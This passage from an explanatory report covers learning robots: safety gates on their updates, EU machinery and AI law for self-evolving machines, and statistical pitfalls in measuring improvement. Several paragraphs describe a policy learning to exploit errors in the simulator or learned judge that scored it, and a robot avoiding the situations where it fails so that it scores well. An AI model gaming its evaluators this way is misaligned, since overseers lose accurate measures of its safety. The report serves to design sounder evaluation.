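2. **Verification gate.** Engineers or an automated system try the update in a simulator or world model before it reaches the robot.
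3. **Protected skills.** The update must not make the robot worse at a fixed list of safety-critical skills.
4. **Goals.** The robot's objectives must still match what its operators and users want.
5. **Human control.** People can pause all updates, restore an earlier version and lock parts of the system, such as a hard safety rule. Unlike the checks, this protection continues after the robot has loaded the update.

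The limit on the size of a change can depend on how much the robot's engineers know. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a humanoid with a new gripper. Its world model learned from the old gripper, so its predictions about grasping are uncertain. The system would at first allow only small changes to how the robot grasps, then larger ones as the robot gained experience with the new gripper.

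The verification gate is only as reliable as its simulator. A policy trained in a world model can learn to exploit the model's mistakes, and it would then pass a test in the same model. The gate therefore needs a different simulator from the one used for training, or some tests on a real robot.

Nguyen and colleagues identify two main gaps in existing systems. They found no humanoid system that enforces the third check, which would guard against forgetting a rarely used safety skill. The other gap is that safeguards largely ignore changes in the robot's body. If a worn joint moves differently from the simulated one, every check that uses the simulator becomes less reliable. (In their conclusion, they name the lack of a shared benchmark as the second gap instead.)

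A fleet that pools its recordings also needs checks on its training data, because corrupted recordings from a few robots could change how every robot behaves. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) lists training data from unvetted sources among the particular weak points of VLAs.

Companies can choose whether to adopt these proposed checks. Nguyen and colleagues point out that robot-safety standards are written for machines whose behaviour stays fixed after certification. European law has begun to deal with machines that change.

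### What European law requires

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), is due to apply from 20 January 2027. According to its preamble, machines can now learn new actions, and the manufacturer's pre-sale risk assessment should cover software updates already foreseen and risks from an "intended evolution" of the machine's behaviour.

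Machines with "self-evolving behaviour" face further requirements. According to CEMA, the European association of farm machinery makers, the risk assessment must consider how the machine will behave after sale, including the space it moves in and the tasks it performs. The manufacturer must also ensure the machine stores data on the decisions made by its safety software. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, an official summary, adds that an outside body must assess self-evolving systems that use machine learning to perform a safety function. This applies to safety components sold separately and to machines with such systems built in.

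The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". Intertek (2025), a testing company, reports considerable debate about the term and warns that it may cover more than many engineers assume.

The European Union regulation exempts machines specially built for research and used temporarily in laboratories. This exemption would cover the robots in many experiments like those described so far. The regulation also exempts household appliances that come under certain other product laws, so it is unclear whether it applies to a laundry robot in a private home.

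The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, changed how the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, applies to machinery. Most of the Act's requirements for high-risk AI will no longer apply directly to machines. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, covering matters such as risk management and monitoring after sale. These must apply by 2 August 2028, the same date as the AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI in other regulated products. According to EUROGIP, a French occupational safety organisation, manufacturers should in principle no longer need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

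The AI Act's provisions on systems that keep learning will therefore reach robots only indirectly. As adopted in 2024, the Act requires developers of such high-risk systems to reduce the risk that biased outputs distort later training, and the Commission must carry over this requirement. Under the Act, a substantial modification also requires a new assessment, but changes that the provider planned in advance and described in the first assessment and its documents don't count as one. The Commission doesn't have to carry over this exception, but the Machinery Regulation already has a similar one.

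### A factory robot retrained every week

Suppose a manufacturer retrains a box-packing robot in a German factory every weekend on that week's recordings. Under the Machinery Regulation, each update is a substantial modification only if the manufacturer didn't foresee or plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. To count as one, it must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety controls, or new measures to keep the machine stable and strong enough. Whoever makes a substantial modification must carry out a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a machine meets the safety requirements.

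| Weekly update | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer planned it before sale, and the robot stays within the speed and space it assessed | No new assessment |
| Nobody planned it, and the arm now moves so fast that it needs a new light curtain and changes to the safety controls | New assessment |
| Nobody planned it, and the robot drops more boxes but needs no new protection | No new assessment |
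| The manufacturer planned weekly retraining, but one update creates a hazard that nobody foresaw | Unclear |

The last case is the most important for robots that learn from experience, because manufacturers can plan the training but can't know exactly what the robot will learn. The definition doesn't specify how detailed a plan must be. "Weekly retraining to improve packing" might be enough, or the manufacturer might have to set limits on speed, force and reach. Such limits would be safer even if they aren't required, since a separate controller could enforce them whatever the model had learned.

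It is also unclear whether this robot counts as self-evolving. Its weights change every weekend but stay fixed while it works, and engineers decide when to retrain it. The term fits Learning While Deploying better, since its robots receive new weights throughout the day.

The outside assessment is compulsory for a self-evolving robot only if its learned system performs a safety function. If the VLA only packs boxes, and a light curtain and a conventional controller stop the arm whenever someone comes near, the assessment probably isn't required. It probably is required if the manufacturer removes the light curtain and relies on the VLA to slow the arm near people.

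The requirements due in 2028 raise a similar problem. They will apply to high-risk AI, which the AI Act defines partly through the term "safety component". Under the preamble to the 2026 amendment, a system intended solely for automation or better performance has no safety function. But the EU's new definition of a safety component also includes any component whose failure endangers people. A VLA that controls a heavy arm could fit both descriptions.

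Responsibility may shift to the factory if it retrains the robot itself. Whoever makes a substantial modification must carry out a new assessment, and that could be the factory if the manufacturer hadn't planned for customers to retrain the model. A company that builds a robot for its own use counts as its manufacturer and has all of a manufacturer's duties.

Nguyen and colleagues consider it unclear whether the manufacturer or the operator should be responsible if a retrained robot injures someone. They argue that settling this requires a record of what each update changed and how it affected the robot. For the packing robot, the manufacturer could keep the weights, training recordings and test results from every week. Investigators could then run the old versions to find which update introduced the movement that caused the injury.

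## How improvement from experience is measured

Keeping test results from every update is useful only if engineers can compare them, which can be difficult, as published results for Recap show. Amin and colleagues, who developed Recap, found that it more than doubled throughput on the harder tasks. When Wang and colleagues reran it on AgiBot's four long tasks, it scored 0.77, compared with 0.68 for supervised fine-tuning. In the 96-robot study, *Learning from Fleet Experience*, it seemed to make a phone-packing robot slightly worse, with success falling from 79.2% to 75.0%. The three groups measured different things under different conditions, so their results conflict less than they seem to.

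### What each measure counts

A robot's success rate depends on how the study defines success. Amin and colleagues' espresso robot had to serve a drink within 200 seconds, so it could fail just by being slow. The phone-packing robots in the 96-robot study had no overall time limit, but an attempt failed after three empty grasps in a row, or after more than eight seconds without progress in any step.

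A partial-credit score, such as the one Wang and colleagues used for long tasks, gives more information about a five-minute attempt than a pass-or-fail result, but it can be high even if the robot never finishes the task. Throughput is the number of successes per hour. Cycle time is the average length of an attempt. It can mislead by itself, because a robot that fails by dropping a teapot after ten seconds may have a very short cycle time.

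The rate of corrections is the share of time that a person controls the robot, or the number of takeovers per hour. It is the most informative measure for staffing, but it depends on when operators choose to step in. In the new attempts that the 96-robot study collected for Recap, operators controlled the robot for 2.4% of recorded frames on the flower task and 4.5% on phone packing. Despite its lower correction rate, the flower task had 35 failures in 48 attempts, compared with 87 in 458 for phone packing.

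Suppose three policies, A, B and C, pack boxes in five steps. A and B fail only at the first step, and C fails only at the last.

| Policy | Success rate | Partial-credit score | Time per attempt | Boxes per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 0.95 | 90 seconds | 38 |
| B | 80% | 0.80 | 60 seconds | 48 |
| C | 60% | 0.92 | 90 seconds | 24 |

A has the highest success rate, but B packs ten more boxes an hour. B also spoils 12 boxes an hour, compared with two for A, so A is the better choice if a spoiled box costs more than a good one is worth. With partial credit, C scores well above B, although it packs half as many boxes.

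The choice of measure matters for Recap because much of its benefit was speed. After practice, Amin and colleagues' espresso robot succeeded at least 90% of the time and its failure rate had roughly halved, so its earlier success rate must have been about 80% or higher. An increase from 80% to 90% would raise throughput by only an eighth. For throughput to double, the average attempt must also have taken little more than half as long as before. Neither a success rate without a tight time limit nor a score for each step would show much of that gain.

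### Recap under three sets of conditions

All three groups used a value function to label actions "positive" or "negative". Much else differed.

| | Original tests | AgiBot rerun | 96-robot study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | π0.6 | π0.5 | π0 |
| Training before practice | Pretraining with advantage labels, then demonstrations | Demonstrations | Demonstrations, then human corrections |
| Tasks per model | One | Eight | One |
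| Rounds of practice | One or two, depending on the task | Two | One |
| New data | 300 to 960 attempts per round | About 60 robot-hours per round, shared by eight tasks | 48 to 559 attempts per task |
| Share labelled "positive" | Usually about 40% of the robot's own attempts | About 30% | About 30%, plus all corrections |
| Main score | Throughput | Average score per step on long tasks | Success rate |

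The training before practice may be the most important difference. Both reruns introduced the advantage labels only with the practice data, so neither tested the complete recipe.

The phone-packing data also included 978 successful attempts from the earlier correction stage, in which people controlled 58.4% of the frames. Because those frames all counted as "positive", much of what the policy learned to imitate was the operators' movements. The policy had already trained on those corrections once, so it had less to gain from them.

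The 96-robot study also stopped after one round, while Amin and colleagues' box-packing robots needed two rounds to increase their throughput. A second round might have helped the phone-packing robot, but the comparison is weak because the box-packing robots' success rate had already risen after the first round.

The AgiBot rerun is reasonable evidence that Recap can help outside the company that developed it, with a different base model and one policy for eight tasks. The gains were large for tea and juice but close to zero for cocktails and shoes. Wang and colleagues gave every method the same optimiser and learning-rate schedule, which keeps the comparison simple, but these may not have been the best settings for Recap.

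AgiBot researchers worked on both reruns, so the two aren't independent, and each paper compares Recap with a new method that it introduces. So many conditions changed at once that it's impossible to tell from these three papers which one mattered. Finding out would require changing them one at a time. A gain of 0.09 in step scores also can't be converted into boxes or espressos per hour.

### How much of a difference could be luck

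A policy that really succeeds 80% of the time will usually succeed in 87 to 105 of 120 attempts. Researchers show this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of every 100 experiments. The simplest formula works badly near 100%. For 118 successes in 120 attempts, it gives a range of 96.0% to 100.6%, which is impossible. The 96-robot study uses the Wilson interval, which stays between 0% and 100%:

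(p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed success rate, n is the number of attempts and z is 1.96. The starting phone-packing policy succeeded in 95 of 120 attempts, which gives an interval of about 71% to 86%. After fleet learning with 96 robots, the policy succeeded in 118 of 120, which gives about 94% to 99.5%. The intervals do not overlap, so the improvement is very unlikely to be due to luck.

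Recap's result was 90 of 120, with an interval of about 67% to 82%, which overlaps heavily with the starting policy's interval. The interval for the change itself shows that the experiment provides little evidence about phone packing. The table gives the interval for the change on all five tasks, calculated from the published counts.

| Task | Successes before Recap | Successes after Recap | Change in percentage points | 95% interval for the change |
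|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 118 | 114 | −3.3 | −8 to +1 |
| Folding a T-shirt | 103 | 110 | +5.8 | −2 to +14 |
| Phone charging | 72 | 99 | +22.5 | +11 to +34 |
| Stool assembly | 98 | 102 | +3.3 | −6 to +13 |
| Phone packing | 95 | 90 | −4.2 | −15 to +6 |

Recap had a clear effect only on phone charging, where it helped a lot. On the other four tasks combined, successes went from 414 to 416 out of 480. The study therefore doesn't show that Recap makes phone packing worse. It suggests that one round of this version of Recap helped a weak policy but made little difference to policies that human corrections had already made fairly reliable.

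Wang and colleagues don't report how many test attempts their scores are based on, so readers can't calculate similar intervals for the AgiBot rerun. If each task had only 20 attempts, a difference of 0.01 or 0.02 between two methods would be very little evidence that one is better.

Measuring progress gets harder as robots improve. About 40 attempts per policy are enough to tell a 79% success rate from a 98% one. Telling 98% from 99% takes about 2,300 attempts per policy if the test is to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm. At two to three minutes per attempt, each policy would need roughly 96 hours of phone packing, not counting resets. Going from 98% to 99% still matters to a customer because it halves the number of failures. AgiBot's 96 robots could make 2,300 attempts in about an hour and a half, but that would test the policy on the same robots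 that trained it.

### Robots and judges that took no part in training

Tests on held-out robots, which supplied no training data, can show whether a policy has merely adapted to quirks of the robots it practised on, such as a slightly misaligned camera. In the 96-robot study, results differed considerably between the two held-out robots. One phone-charging policy, trained with corrections on eight robots, succeeded in 43 of 60 attempts on the first and 28 of 60 on the second.

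Combining the two robots' results gives a success rate of 59%, with an interval of about 50% to 68%. The individual robots' rates, 72% and 47%, both lie outside that range. The formula accounts for chance variation between attempts but assumes the two robots are identical. Six attempts on each of 20 robots would better show how the policy will work across a fleet than 60 attempts on each of two.

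The people who score the attempts can also bias a result without meaning to. In Wang and colleagues' tea task, trained evaluators used a written rubric to decide whether a pour deserved 1 or had a small flaw and deserved 0.5. The rubric helps, but an evaluator who knows which policy is running may still give a favoured one the benefit of the doubt. Blind comparisons guard against this by not telling evaluators which policy is running.

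Wan and colleagues describe several testing programmes that address these problems. RoboArena runs double-blind comparisons of robot policies, with more than 600 paired attempts, and combines people's preferences into a ranking. The ranking shows which policy people prefer, but not how often the best one succeeds. RoboChallenge runs submitted policies on a shared fleet of real robots and returns a score, so developers don't have to run their own tests.

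PhAIL, which has compared four VLAs, reports the whole distribution of times to success instead of an average. This shows speed and reliability together. For the box-packing example, the distribution might show 40% of boxes finished within one minute and 90% within three.

Neither RoboArena nor RoboChallenge directly tests how well a robot learns. RoboArena compares fixed policies. A team could submit a new version to RoboChallenge after every update, but the scores would measure only each version's performance, not how many boxes the robot spoiled between versions or how much human help it needed to improve.

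### Why a changing policy is harder to test

Test results directly measure only the version tested. If a robot succeeds in 290 of 300 attempts on Monday and receives new weights on Tuesday, Monday's attempts are only indirect evidence about the new policy. Averaging over the whole learning period doesn't solve this, because a robot whose success rate rises steadily from 60% to 90% averages 75%, well below its current rate. The 96-robot study's final figures come from a frozen copy of each policy, taken once training had levelled off.

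Frequent updates also give engineers more chances to pick a version that scored well by luck. Suppose they test 20 successive versions 50 times each, and every version has a true success rate of 80%. The best will still score about 90%. To measure the chosen version fairly, they have to test it again and count only the new attempts.

Statistical guarantees can lapse as well. Suppose a robot has an alarm that gives each attempt a score for how likely it is to fail, and sounds when the score passes a threshold. Engineers can set the threshold by conformal prediction. In this case, they collect successful attempts and choose a threshold that only about 5% of them exceed. If future attempts come from the same distribution, the alarm will sound during no more than about 5% of successes. (This guarantee covers false alarms only, so the alarm may still miss failures.)

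Wan and colleagues point out that such a guarantee can fail when engineers calibrate an alarm on some tasks and use it on others. It can also fail when the tasks stay the same but the robot's model is updated. If practice teaches a laundry robot to fold faster, its successful attempts may differ from those used to calibrate the alarm, and a fifth of them might set it off. The engineers would need to collect new attempts and reset the threshold.

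A learned judge has a similar problem, because its accuracy depends on what it is judging. Wan and colleagues cite *GE-Sim 2.0*, which found that one judge's accuracy differed by eight percentage points between recorded videos and videos generated by a world model. An updated robot may also make kinds of attempts that were rare when engineers tested the judge.

The problem is worse if the judge also supplied the reward during training. Wan and colleagues explain that a judge's occasional errors tend to average out when it only ranks finished policies, but a policy trained on the judge's scores can learn to exploit those errors.

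Suppose a robot succeeds half the time before practice, and the judge wrongly passes one failure in ten. The measured success rate is then 55%. After practice, the robot actually succeeds 60% of the time, but half of its remaining failures are of a kind that the judge wrongly passes. The measured rate is now 80%, an increase of 25 percentage points when the real increase was 10.

The final test therefore needs a judge that was not used in training. A second learned model may not be independent enough. In the wrong-drawer experiment, training with either of two reward models made the same error more common, so using one of them to check a robot trained with the other might have hidden the problem. A person, or a sensor that measures how far the correct drawer has opened, would be a better check.

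### Measuring a series of updates

Nguyen and colleagues argue that engineers should evaluate how a learning robot changes over time, as well as how it performs at a single point. They warn that a robot can score misleadingly well on a fixed test if it has learned to avoid situations where it is likely to fail. They propose four measures: adaptation rate, forgetting rate, transient cost and safety-regression rate.

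The adaptation rate shows how quickly a robot recovers after something changes, such as a camera being knocked out of place. It is 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest number of updates δ that satisfies

u(τ₀ + δ) ≥ (1 − ε) · u(before)

Here τ₀ is the update step at which the change happens, u is average performance and ε is the shortfall engineers will accept. Suppose a robot folds 50 shirts an hour, but only 30 after its camera moves. The next three updates raise this to 41, 46 and 49. With ε set at 10%, the robot has recovered once it reaches 45 shirts an hour. That takes two updates, so the adaptation rate is 0.5.

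The formula counts updates rather than hours, so using it to compare a robot that gets new weights every few minutes with one that engineers retrain every weekend would be misleading. It also records only the first recovery, so the adaptation rate would still be 0.5 even if the third update had cut the robot's output to 20 shirts an hour.

A laundry could track the other three with its own simple calculations, which need not match the survey's exact formulas. For transient cost, it could count the shortfall in folded shirts during the recovery. If each version works for ten hours, the robot folds 200 fewer shirts than usual before the first update and 90 fewer before the second, a total of 290. For forgetting, it could average the change in success rate over skills the robot had already mastered. If the success rate falls by one percentage point for towels, ten for trousers and one for socks,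 the average loss is four points.

An average like that could hide the loss of an essential skill, such as stopping when a hand gets in the way. The laundry could therefore test each safety skill separately and record how often an update makes one worse. If one update in 20 does so, the safety-regression rate is 5%. Nguyen and colleagues propose a similar check that covers only protected skills, so a robot can still forget outdated knowledge, such as how its old gripper moved.

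No shared test yet covers all this. Nguyen and colleagues list nine representative benchmarks, simulators and datasets for humanoid learning, but only LIBERO, the simulated set of household tasks, is aimed at learning over a series of tasks. They want future tests to include changes to the robot's own body, such as wear or a replaced part, and to check physical safety throughout.

The number of attempts needed could be a bigger obstacle than the choice of measures. Detecting that an update has reduced a safety skill's success rate from 99% to 98% takes about 2,300 attempts with the new version and as many with the old one. A robot with 20 protected skills and weekly updates would need 46,000 new attempts every week.
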